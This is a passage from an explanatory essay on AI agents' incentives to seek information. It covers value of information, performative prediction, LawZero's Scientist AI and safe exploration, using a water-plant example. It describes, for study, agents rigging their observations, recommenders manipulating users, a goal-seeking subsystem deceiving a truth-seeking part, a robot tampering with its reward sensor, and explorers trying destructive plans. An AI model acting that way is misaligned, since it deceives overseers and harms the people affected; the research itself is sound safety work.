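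Ramsey drew a curve to illustrate his version, and the same picture works for the plant. Let p be the agent's probability that A is right. Running A is worth 40 + 60p and running B is worth 100 − 60p, so the value of the best choice, plotted against p, forms a V with its lowest point at 70, when p is one half, and its ends at 100. The jar test moves the agent from the bottom of the V to p = 0.2 or p = 0.8, where the height is 88. Because the curve is convex, the average height after a test can't be lower than the height before it, provided the agent's possible posteriors average out to its present belief, as they do for anyone who updates by the rules of probability.

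Negative entropy is also a convex function of the agent's beliefs, and this connects the two measures. According to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), every decision problem corresponds to a convex function of the agent's beliefs, and every such function corresponds to a decision problem. For negative entropy, the decision is what forecast to make. Suppose an agent's only job is to state a probability for each hypothesis, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. It does best by stating its real beliefs, and its expected score is then the negative entropy of those beliefs. For this agent, the value of information equals the expected information gain. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) describe Lindley's measure as a proper utility function, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts.

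So an agent that collects bits has a goal, which is to forecast θ as well as possible, including any parts that nobody will use. This may be sensible when nobody knows what the knowledge will be for. When more than one decision depends on the same fact, the value of learning it is the sum of its values for each decision. If a neighbouring town drew on the same river and faced the same choice between A and B, the jar test would be worth 36 points instead of 18, an example of the effect in the title of *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026).

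### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about what an agent can expect by its own probabilities, so a particular test can still mislead it. The jar test, for example, favours the wrong regime one time in five. An agent certain of a false hypothesis will assign zero value to every test of it, since it expects no result to change its mind.

As Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*, the proof also assumes that running the experiment does not change the facts that matter or the actions available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A trial of a regime on a real town can also break this assumption.

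The guarantee also requires the agent to be sure that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly but then picks the worst action. Neither should expect to gain from free information. The guarantee can also fail for a satisficer, which need not pick the best action.

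Some other conditions are more technical. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three of them:

- act-state independence, which means that the agent's choice of action doesn't change how likely the possible states of the world are;
- dynamic consistency, which means that the agent will later carry out the plan that looks best to it now;
- countably additive proper priors, which means that the agent's starting probabilities add up in the normal way and total 1, even over an infinite list of hypotheses.

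Act-state independence often fails in dealings with other people, and extra information can then do harm. For example, if a chemical supplier learns that the plant has found that only regime B works, the supplier may raise the price of the coagulant B needs. The plant might then pay more than if it had not found this out.

Skyrms also shows that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. His example is a variation on Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box, or that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A fairly reliable psychological test has already predicted its choice, and the experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the predicted choice was that box alone. An evidential agent refuses a free look inside the opaque box before choosing. It can foresee that after looking it would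 take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

In another respect, the theorem is more general than Good's proof suggests, because the agent doesn't need to learn a definite fact. It only needs to trust the coming change in its beliefs, meaning that if it knew it would later give a claim a probability of 0.9, it would give it 0.9 now. The theorem therefore also covers an agent that merely thinks, without observing anything. A maximiser that trusts its own reasoning can expect to do at least as well by thinking before it chooses, just as it can by experimenting, provided that doing so uses up nothing it values.

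### Estimating the two measures

The plant example has two hypotheses and each test has two results, so anyone can calculate these figures by hand. In real problems, researchers use Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that chooses experiments by calculations like Lindley's. The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes the standard procedure. The investigator writes down a prior (the probabilities of the hypotheses before the experiment) and builds a simulator that generates possible results for each hypothesis and design. A computer then searches for the design with the highest expected information gain.

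The difficulty is in the calculation of that gain. Another way to write it is as the average, over simulated pairs of a hypothesis and a result, of

log₂ p(y | θ, ξ) − log₂ p(y | ξ)

The first part, the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, often comes directly from the simulator. The second part, the probability of the result across all hypotheses, has no ready formula, as *On Estimating the Gradient of the Expected Information Gain* (2023) notes. A simple program has to estimate it separately for each simulated result by averaging over many hypotheses. With 1,000 results and 1,000 fresh hypotheses for each, that takes a million evaluations. If the simulator models a town's pipes and takes a minute per evaluation, scoring one design would take almost two years.

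Much of the research is about reducing this computation. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) combines many rough, quick estimates with a few precise ones. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) deals with slow simulators and a finite list of designs. Li, Baptista and Marzouk (2024), in *Expected information gain estimation via density approximations*, fit flexible approximations to the probability distributions and use them in place of the exact ones. They work out how to divide a limited number of simulations between fitting the approximation and averaging over results. When a problem has very many unknowns or measurements, they compress these into fewer dimensions and calculate an upper limit on the information lost.

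Li and colleagues' definition also allows the agent to ask about something other than the whole of θ. A simulator of the town's water might have thousands of unknowns, such as the roughness of each pipe, when the town only needs to know which regime is safe. Goal-oriented design replaces θ in Lindley's formula with the quantity of interest, here the choice between A and B. A trial that reveals a great deal about pipe roughness is then valued only for what that implies about the regimes. Under this measure, the value of the town hall question drops from 3 bits to zero.

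Goal-oriented design therefore removes the worst disagreement with value of information, but some remains because the method still ignores what is at stake. An agent that is 90% sure of A would still expect 0.1 bits from the jar test that couldn't change its decision. To take stakes into account, the investigator has to add utilities and estimate Howard's formula, which is hard because the program must find the best action separately for every simulated result. With two regimes, this only requires comparing two numbers each time, but if the agent can set the dose, the acidity and the timing anywhere within a range, every simulated result requires solving an optimisation problem. If the program's estimates are noisy, it will also tend to pick actions whose estimates are too high by luck, which makes the average too high.

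## When does the search for knowledge become action on the world?

Expected information gain and value of information rank experiments by what the agent would learn. Neither measures how an experiment affects the world, and some ways of learning affect it much more than others. To let an agent learn freely while restraining how it acts, someone has to decide which ways of learning count as acting.

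### Six ways to learn

The agent at the water plant could learn more about regimes A and B in at least six ways. They are ordered roughly by how much they change outside the agent, from least to most.

The agent can update on data that arrive anyway, such as the hourly readings. It makes no choice in doing so, because its earlier probabilities and the new readings determine its posterior. Updating also does not change the town.

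An agent can spend more computation on the data it already has, choosing what to calculate and when to stop. It can't change the answers, since a calculation gives the same result whoever does it, but it uses electricity and machines. This hardly matters for one calculation, but it would matter a lot for the paperclip system that MIRI researchers imagined, which spent every resource it had on checking its count of paperclips.

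An agent that can read old records but not alter them still chooses which ones to read. That choice gives it some influence over what it, or anyone who relies on its reports, will later believe. Reading can also intrude on people. If the agent opens households' medical files to look for stomach illness, the households may object even though no entry changes.

An agent can ask a person. Unlike an old record, the person's answer doesn't exist until the agent asks, and the question itself has effects. If the agent asks an operator whether regime B has ever damaged old pipes, the operator may start to avoid regime B. The wording of the question may also influence the reply.

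An agent can intervene on a system, which is the only way to answer some questions, as the example of the two-coin patients showed. In a district trial, the same intervention produces the observation and any harm.

Finally, it can build an instrument, such as a network of corrosion sensors in the pipes. The sensors remain after they have answered the original question, and they provide data for later decisions that nobody had in mind when the agent requested the sensors. The robotic laboratories in the Parkinson's example would be instruments of this kind, built on a scale that harms the biosphere.

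*The Scientist AI*, an essay by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from the research organisation LawZero, calls the range of actions open to a system its affordances. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Most of the six ways of learning require more affordances than the one before. The essay treats affordances as one part of agency, alongside intelligence and goal-directedness, and argues that a system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular way. So an agent's motives matter as well as its affordances.

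### A test for motives

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that can help find such motives. Its points, called nodes, stand for the agent's decisions and utility, and for other facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent knows the fact when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to tell from the arrows alone, without any numbers, what an agent could have reason to observe or control.

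To apply their criterion for value of information, an investigator adds an arrow from a fact to the decision. The fact can have value of information if and only if it is still informative about the utility that the decision affects, given the agent's choice and everything else it observes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the example, an applicant's school affects the grade but gender doesn't, so the predictor can gain from knowing the school but not the gender. When there are several decisions, the investigator deletes arrows that fail the test until all the remaining ones pass. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved that the remaining arrows from ordinary facts are the ones that can have value. Their proof covers a class of diagrams that includes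 every case in which the agent remembers all it has seen and done.

The criterion applies only to facts that the decision doesn't affect, because an agent can't see the result of an act before choosing that act. An experiment therefore involves at least two decisions, one to run it and a later one that uses the result.

An incentive to control a variable is harder to define. Older work defined the value of control, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes as the most a decision maker should pay a wizard to control an uncertain variable. A variable can be worth controlling just to obtain better information, and the same preprint gives the example of a step count. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that the older definition overstates an agent's incentives. By that definition, a chess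 program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way of doing so.

One analysis of incentives counts only the influence that the agent has. In its example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. Students' attendance and illnesses both affect the test results, but the lecturer's decision affects only attendance, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance but not illness.

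Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Suppose D is the decision, X the variable and U the utility. They write X_d for the value that X would have if the agent had chosen some option d, and U_{X_d} for the utility if X took that value while everything else about the agent's choice stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

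E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

The decision's effect through X alone then changes the utility. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from D through X to U.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, and the opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions, for instance by making users emotional and easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing users' opinions.

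The criterion shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and it works only if the arrows are drawn correctly. It assumes that agents follow optimal policies, so for a satisficer or a quantilizer it shows what a stronger optimiser would exploit, which the milder agent might not. It also does not detect side effects. If a district trial makes households ill but the agent's score depends only on readings at the plant's outlet, the agent has no incentive either to make them ill or to protect them.

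### The path through the observation

The simplest experiment, followed by a decision that uses its result, looks like this:

choice of test → test result → choice of regime → points

The test result and the points both depend on which regime is right, so the result has value of information for choosing a regime.

Everitt and colleagues state their criteria for a single decision, but they note that an investigator can reduce several decisions to one by fixing the policies for the later ones. If the plant always runs the regime that the test favours, the result determines the regime, and choosing the regime is no longer a separate decision. A chain of arrows then leads from the choice of test, through the result, to the points, so the agent can have an incentive to control the result.

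Leaving aside any harm to the people who drink the water, the earlier figures for the plant make a town trial the agent's best choice, with an expected 99.4 points. If the trial's result were only as reliable as a jar test and everything else stayed the same, the agent would expect 88, so the extra reliability adds 11.4 points.

The incentive is harmless here because the agent can earn more points only by making the result more accurate. But the diagram would be the same if a convenient result earned more points than an accurate one. If the points came from outlet readings that regime B happened to make look better than they should, the agent would do better when the test favoured B, whether or not B was the better regime. This is the problem of rigging what one learns. A milder rule for choosing the regime would not remove the path as long as the regime still depended on the result.

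Almost every way of learning involves a similar path, because what an agent sees nearly always depends on something it chose. The important difference is what else the choice affects along that path.

| Way of learning | On a path from the agent's choice to its goal | Affected as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Updating on readings that arrive anyway | Nothing | Nothing |
| Spending computation | The results it calculates | Electricity and machine time |
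| Choosing records | Which records it sees | The privacy of anyone they describe |
| Asking an operator | The operator's opinion and answer | The operator's time |
| Running a jar test | The water in the jars | Almost nothing |
| Trialling a regime in a district | The water in the district's pipes | The households' health, if the score leaves it out |
| Building sensors | The sensors and all their later readings | The materials, and the streets that workers dig up |

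The search for knowledge becomes action on the world, in the sense that matters for motives, when the agent's choice affects what it will see by affecting something people care about. Ranking experiments this way gives a different order from ranking them by physical disruption. Asking an operator a question disturbs less than a jar test, but it can give the agent a reason to influence a person's opinion, while the jar test gives it a reason to influence only some river water.

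### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An agent can also affect the world without choosing any experiment, by making forecasts that people act on. A forecast of shortages may change how shoppers behave, whereas a forecast of a river's level does not change the level. Machine learning researchers call this effect performative prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues list older names for it, including the self-fulfilling prophecy in sociology and reflexivity in economics.

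Suppose the agent publishes a weekly probability that the town's shops will run out of bottled water. If it publishes less than 50%, people shop as usual and the shops run out in 20% of weeks. If it publishes 50% or more, people stock up and the shops run out in 95% of weeks. A forecast of 20% and a forecast of 95% would therefore both be correct.

But the two forecasts don't score equally well. With the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for a correct forecast is the uncertainty that remains, which is 0.72 bits for the 20% forecast and 0.29 bits for the 95% one. An agent that picks the forecast with the best expected score would publish 95% and cause a rush on the shops every week. In a causal influence diagram, arrows lead from the forecast to the shoppers and from the shoppers to the score, so the agent has an incentive to control the shoppers, even though its only goal is accuracy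 and its only action is to publish a number.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term performative prediction in 2020, distinguished stable forecasts from optimal ones. A stable forecast is the best one for the world it brings about, and both 20% and 95% are stable. An optimal forecast has the lowest error once its own effects are included, and only 95% is optimal. A forecaster that ignores its own effects and retrains each week on the latest results will settle on a stable forecast. It moves to 20% if it starts at 40%, and to 95% if it starts at 60%, so it can cause a rush without any incentive to do so.

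Whether a learning system goes further and exploits its own influence depends on how people train it. In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the distribution of its own inputs. They built small tests in which a learner could do better later by giving up some reward now, although its designers wanted it to care only about the present. Some learners made that trade when the researchers added an outer training loop that compared learners by performance and favoured the best ones. In a simulated recommendation task, strong learners trained this way improved their scores partly by changing the users. Moving learners between environments, so that they did not benefit from the changes they had caused, helped to prevent this behaviour. The evidence comes from toy environments, but it shows that designers can create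 an incentive to influence the world by accident, since nobody had told the learners to influence anything.

### A predictor without a stake

LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a system that learns without crossing this line. Its proposed Scientist AI would estimate how likely claims about the world are to be true, without preferring any outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues describe two components, a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an estimator that assigns them probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it judges the generator's arguments, some of which may be misleading.

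The designers want to achieve that neutrality partly through the training data, using a method they call contextualization. The system trains on the fact that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, not on the claim itself. It then has to infer whether the claim is true, and it learns what people assert and want without adopting their beliefs or desires.

The other safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training rewards or penalises an estimate for what happens after someone uses it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and its target is the posterior given that dataset and a broad prior. Developers may not use the accuracy of deployed forecasts to choose between saved versions of the predictor. They can add observations of the effects of deployment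 only to a larger dataset for a later training run. This removes the causal link from a forecast's effects to the training reward, much as the separate click model does for the recommender.

Bengio and colleagues also state the property mathematically. Roughly, if two futures are mirror images that the prior treats as equally likely, swapping them should not affect training. In one of their examples, forecasts nudge a number that drifts randomly up or down from zero. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. The researchers acknowledge that it could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image.

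Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a predictor that would be dangerous in use because it underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The limit is R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To show why R might be tiny, they imagine a harm that requires 10,000 separate false safety judgements. If one predictor in 100 made each of these judgements, and the errors were independent, the share would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and they accept that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. The proof is a few lines of algebra once one assumes that C is limited, so the argument depends on that assumption, which consequence invariance makes more plausible but doesn't prove.

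For the bottled water problem, the designers would ask a series of hypothetical questions, such as how likely the shops would be to run out if the system published 30%. Software outside the predictor would then look for a forecast q that matches the prediction made on the assumption that the system publishes q:

q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q))

Here Q is the predictor, y is the event that the shops run out, and x is the context of the question. Both 20% and 95% satisfy the equation, so the software needs a rule for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast with the lower predicted harm, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the one that commits least about the future. Either rule gives 20%. This is still a choice about what will happen in the shops, but people wrote the rule and can inspect it. If no forecast satisfies the equation, for instance because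 a warning of shortage makes people save enough water to prevent one, the software picks a forecast that comes as close as possible. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem. The records contain only the forecasts that the system published.

The system also would not look for evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues explain in a note that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages them and does not seek an experiment to tell them apart. If its prior gave equal weight to the two worlds with identical patient records, it would predict a 62.5% recovery rate if everyone were treated, which is wrong in both worlds. At the water plant, it would give each regime a 50% chance of being right and would not request even a jar test.

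### Who chooses the next data?

Bengio and colleagues base their case for accuracy on a dataset that, as it grows, reveals everything observable facts could reveal about the world's causal structure. By the causal hierarchy theorem, passive records alone will not normally reveal all of that, so someone has to run experiments. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that designers could create small situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome, and add the results to the training data. These would be experiments, but people would choose and run them.

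Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior steers events towards harm. An honest predictor would then reproduce this bias, because its target is that posterior. They think such a selection would be difficult to make and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they do not analyse deliberate attacks. Their safety argument therefore assumes neutral data collection without explaining how to achieve it.

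Data can also become lopsided without anyone intending it. If the plant's operators follow a forecast and run regime A, next year's logs will contain another year of A and very little about how regime B affects the town's older pipes. The forecast has then influenced the data used to train the next predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that training doesn't reward a predictor for manipulating future data, because each run uses a fixed dataset. But the forecast still influences later datasets. They also forbid developers from letting the results of deployment shape the selection of later predictors. That rule would be hard to keep over many years, since people tend to keep funding tools that have worked well. If they did so here, they would act as an outer loop like the one Krueger and his co-authors added.

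The town's engineers could also ask the predictor which trial would be most informative and then run it. Fornasiere and colleagues write that users have no channel for giving the system a drive to experiment, but the engineers already have their own drive to experiment. Together with the predictor, they would form a system that experiments, and whether it was mild would depend on how they chose the trials. The same would be true if software chose them. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the predictor may be an agent even if the predictor is not, and leave the safety of such agents to future work.

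### A truth-seeking part inside a larger agent

A designer could also place a truth-seeking component inside an agent that acts. In "Subsystem Alignment" (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant imagine an agent in which one part wants only accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to pursue a goal. If the part with the goal becomes much stronger, it may try to fool the truth-seeking part into believing that all is well, instead of achieving the goal. They add that a truth-seeking part that is too strong could also lead to bad outcomes.

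At the plant, a component that optimised only for information would choose the town trial, even though the district trial is almost as useful for the decision. It would have no reason to consider the risk to the people who drink the water. It would also have a reason to request more sensors, computers and trials as long as anything remained uncertain, whether or not the answers affected the water.

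Demski and Garrabrant concede that it isn't very realistic to treat the parts of a system as separate agents with their own goals. But they think it is hard to keep parts from working against each other, especially if nobody built those parts intentionally.

The Scientist AI's estimator is meant to avoid this problem by assigning probabilities without seeking evidence. If the engineers asked, it could rank the trials by how much each would reduce its uncertainty, but it would not request any. The problem would return if a designer added a component to request experiments and set it to maximise expected information gain.

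## How much can an agent learn if it may not try everything?

A component that requests experiments as long as anything remains uncertain would eventually have the agent try everything it could. Common standards of success in reinforcement learning require nearly as much exploration, which is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Limiting the agent's exploration makes it safer but prevents it from learning some facts, and which facts depends on how its designers limit it.

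### The price of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues describe BayesExp in a setting where an agent acts forever. At each step it picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of its policy is a weighted average of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know what environment it is in, and it treats every environment that a computer could simulate as possible.

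Such an agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments, the value of its policy approaches the highest value achievable from its current position. In the strong version, the gap between the two values shrinks to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, the gap's average over time shrinks to zero, which leaves room for occasional bursts of exploration. An agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better there. Low regret is a much harder standard, because it compares the agent with what it could have earned if it had known the environment from the start.

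Cohen and colleagues prove that even the easier standard is dangerous for an agent to meet. Their first theorem concerns agents that meet the strong version. Under one condition on the environment, any event that can be defined exactly, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would have at least a fixed chance of causing it. The paper calls an agent incapacitated if it has lost access to its own destruction, and compares it to a patient in a mental hospital who may not have a pen. The second theorem concerns the weak version. The event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible, which means that the situations in which the agent could cause it no longer take up a lasting share of its time.

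Both proofs use what Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma. According to this lemma, if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often start from it and follow any given plan that a computer could carry out, for any given number of steps.

To see why, suppose the agent tries the plan 99 times and then never again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the 100th try, after which every reward is 1 forever. The agent sees the same evidence in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it passes up a value of 1 for a lower one every time the situation recurs, so it is not optimal there. But by definition it must be optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works for any other number of tries, so the agent can never stop trying the plan.

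The claim "settles for less" depends on the condition on the environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under this assumption, no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching 1. If the agent were already getting almost the highest reward at almost every step, it would lose nothing by ignoring the plan. The assumption is less restrictive than it looks, since it still allows the highest reward to turn up infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues add that existing asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp, get themselves destroyed or incapacitated even where the assumption fails.

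The rest of the proof is arithmetic. If each try of a plan has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that limit is about 37% after 1,000 tries and less than 0.005% after 10,000. At the water plant, the plan might be to run for a day at ten times the normal dose, with a small chance of ruining the plant for good. The agent would keep returning to this plan, because no number of bad days proves that the next one will be bad.

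Someone could prevent the overdose by fitting a valve that limits the dose. The overdose would then be inaccessible, which satisfies the theorem without any harm. Cohen and colleagues accept that an event can become inaccessible for reasons that don't amount to real incapacitation. But someone has to remove the option, because the agent won't refrain by itself.

One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not be sure and might be missing out all the time. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

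The theorems don't show how soon the disaster comes, and the tries may become very rare. Ruin with probability 1 over an infinite future is also less remarkable than it sounds, because human operators with a fixed yearly chance of a fatal error would eventually ruin the plant too. A more serious objection is that the result depends on taking every computable environment seriously, including one where the 100th overdose brings permanent bliss, which an engineer would dismiss at once. Cohen and colleagues would probably agree, since they conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong requirement for an agent in a dangerous world.

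### An agent that decides it knows enough

A Bayes-optimal agent, which chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to its own probabilities, does not have to try everything. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second either never pays, or pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the second action never paying, 1/4 to it paying from the start, 1/12 to it paying from the next step, and less and less to later steps. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

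An agent that always pulls the first lever gets a value of 0.5. If it pulls the second lever once at the start, it has a 1/4 chance of finding a lever that pays 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one reward and goes back to the first lever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so exploring is better than not exploring. But suppose the agent tries the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing. That eliminates every hypothesis in which the lever had started paying by then, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Even if the other 1/103 were certain to bring a reward of 1 from now on, another try would be worth at most

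(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent goes back to the first lever for good. It is still uncertain, and another try would still give it some information, but the information costs more than it is worth. For one last try to be worthwhile, the agent would need to think there was at least a 1 in 11 chance that the lever was now paying.

If the second lever starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will never find out, and it will get half of what it could have. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a general version of this result, which Laurent Orseau proved and called the "good enough effect". For any agent that considers every computable environment possible and maximises expected value, there is an environment in which, from some point on, its value stays 0.5 below the best available. In the proof, the agent can stay where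 it is and get a reward of 0.5 per step, or walk down a long corridor that gives no reward. After enough unrewarded walks it stops checking, so it misses the change if the corridor later leads somewhere better.

Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given the alternative. But an agent can also stop for bad reasons. Leike shows how to choose an agent's initial probabilities so that it sticks to any given computable policy, however poor, as long as it expects slightly more than a minimal reward from it. For each environment, the designer adds a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it, and puts most of the initial probability on the twins. Nothing the agent sees while following the policy can distinguish an environment from its twin, so it keeps believing that departing would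 probably end its reward.

Leike calls this a dogmatic prior. Something similar could happen at the plant if the operators had learned from their predecessors that regime B would wreck the pipes. Thirty years of running regime A without trouble would give them no evidence against that belief.

Whether the agent is right to stop exploring therefore depends on how accurate its beliefs are, and once it stops, it no longer collects the evidence that could correct them. Leike also discusses an older theorem by Marcus Hutter, which implies that a Bayesian agent can still learn to act optimally from a history in which some other policy explored enough. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, a trusted person or system that chooses exploratory actions for it.

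### How long a quantilizer waits

A quantilizer's base distribution limits how much it explores, whatever its beliefs. If the operators take an action with probability p, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most p/q, and the same bound limits its hidden harm. In Carey's short proof, only the action at the cut-off needs an argument. It gets the probability left over from the higher-ranked actions. This is at most its base probability divided by q, because the actions from the cut-off upwards make up at least a fraction q of the base distribution.

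Suppose the operators would take some action once in a million decisions, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 decisions on average, so the expected wait for the first try is at least 10,000 decisions. That is over 27 years if it makes one decision a day, or about 14 months if it makes one an hour. In a year of daily decisions, the chance that it tries the action even once is at most 3.6%, and the chance would be zero if the operators never took the action.

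The table gives the shortest possible average wait, in decisions, for different values of q. The last row gives the limit on the quantilizer's expected hidden harm relative to the operators'.

| How often the operators take the action | q = 1 (imitation) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 decisions | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Once in 1,000,000 decisions | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
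| Never | No tries | No tries | No tries | No tries |
| Limit on hidden harm | 1 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

A quantilizer can try rare actions ten times sooner only if its designer accepts a ten times higher limit on hidden harm.

These waits are also the best case, because they assume that the agent ranks the action near the top. Suppose the operators run regime B one day in 200, and q is 0.1. If the agent ranks B above everything else, it will run B about one day in 20. If it ranks B below the top tenth, it will never run B, although an agent that imitated the operators would run it one day in 200. A quantilizer that wrongly ranks B this low would therefore learn less about B than an imitator would, and it could not discover the mistake from its own actions.

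On the other hand, a quantilizer learns something from its own actions that it couldn't learn from the operators' logs. It chooses at random, so its choice doesn't depend on anything it hasn't observed, such as how clear the river looked to the operators. If both regimes are in its top fraction, it in effect tosses a coin between them, as the doctor did to tell the two worlds of patients apart. It therefore runs a randomised trial without intending to, but only among actions it already considers good.

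Experiments that take several steps pose a further problem. To learn what is at the end of Leike's corridor, an agent has to walk all the way down it. Suppose that a useful trial of an unusual regime takes ten days in a row, and that the quantilizer draws each day's action separately, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that regime. The chance of ten such draws in a row is at most 1 in 10⁴⁰. If it draws a whole plan at once instead, the probability of a ten-day trial is at most 1/q times the operators' own probability of running one. How much a quantilizer can learn therefore depends partly on whether its designers define an action as one day's dose or as a plan for a whole month.

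A quantilizer would lose its guarantee if designers let it occasionally try something outside the base distribution. Carey shows that if a strategy gives any probability to an action the operators never take, there is no limit to how badly it might do. The guarantee rests on the operators' usual behaviour, which provides no evidence about actions they never take. The same problem arises with any exact value on a continuous scale, such as a dose of exactly 31.4 milligrams, because the operators would choose exactly that dose with probability zero. A quantilizer should therefore spread its choice randomly over a range of doses, so that its chance of choosing a dose in any interval is at most 1/q times the operators' chance.

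*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a heap of apples to explain the appeal of quantilizing. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a person who picks at random will almost certainly avoid it. By the same reasoning, that person will almost certainly miss the one exceptional apple. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies this to a system that draws only once from what a good person might do. The system is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in its base distribution.

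The base distribution therefore determines how much a mild agent can learn. The quantilizer will run a jar test roughly every Monday if the operators do. But if they have never trialled B in a district, the quantilizer's beliefs about what B would do to the town's older pipes will stay close to its initial guess, however many years it runs the plant.

### Learning about places without going there

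An agent can fill some of that gap by learning about a regime it never runs from other towns' trials, the chemistry of coagulants or people who have seen the regime at work. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which an agent needs to learn how good a situation is but some situations give false rewards. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

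In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can learn the reward of a situation only by being in it. The robot's only evidence about the shower is the readings it gets there, which are false. But if it can ask a person in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth, it can learn the truth without relying on those readings. Everitt and colleagues prove that this works if the agent can hear about each situation from at least one place known to be reliable, or from enough separate sources. If at most five sources give false reports, eleven are enough, because at least six reports must be true. They think stories, which can describe any situation from anywhere, could provide enough sources.

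Reports from other towns could correct a mistaken belief about regime B in the same way, but they could not correct a mistaken belief about the state of this town's older pipes.

Everitt and colleagues also propose a quantilizing agent for cases where richer data aren't available. Unlike the quantilizer at the plant, it wanders at random until it has visited every state (every situation it could be in). It then picks at random one of the states whose observed reward was above a threshold, goes there and stays. If at most 0.1% of the states give false rewards, its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that under the same conditions, agents that simply maximise expected reward can miss almost all of the possible reward.

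This agent is mild only in its final choice. Before that it explores without restraint, and the result depends on it always being able to get from any state to any other. In a world like that, trying everything takes time but does no lasting damage. At a plant, trying every possible dose might do lasting damage and end the agent's work early.

### Only where there is a way back

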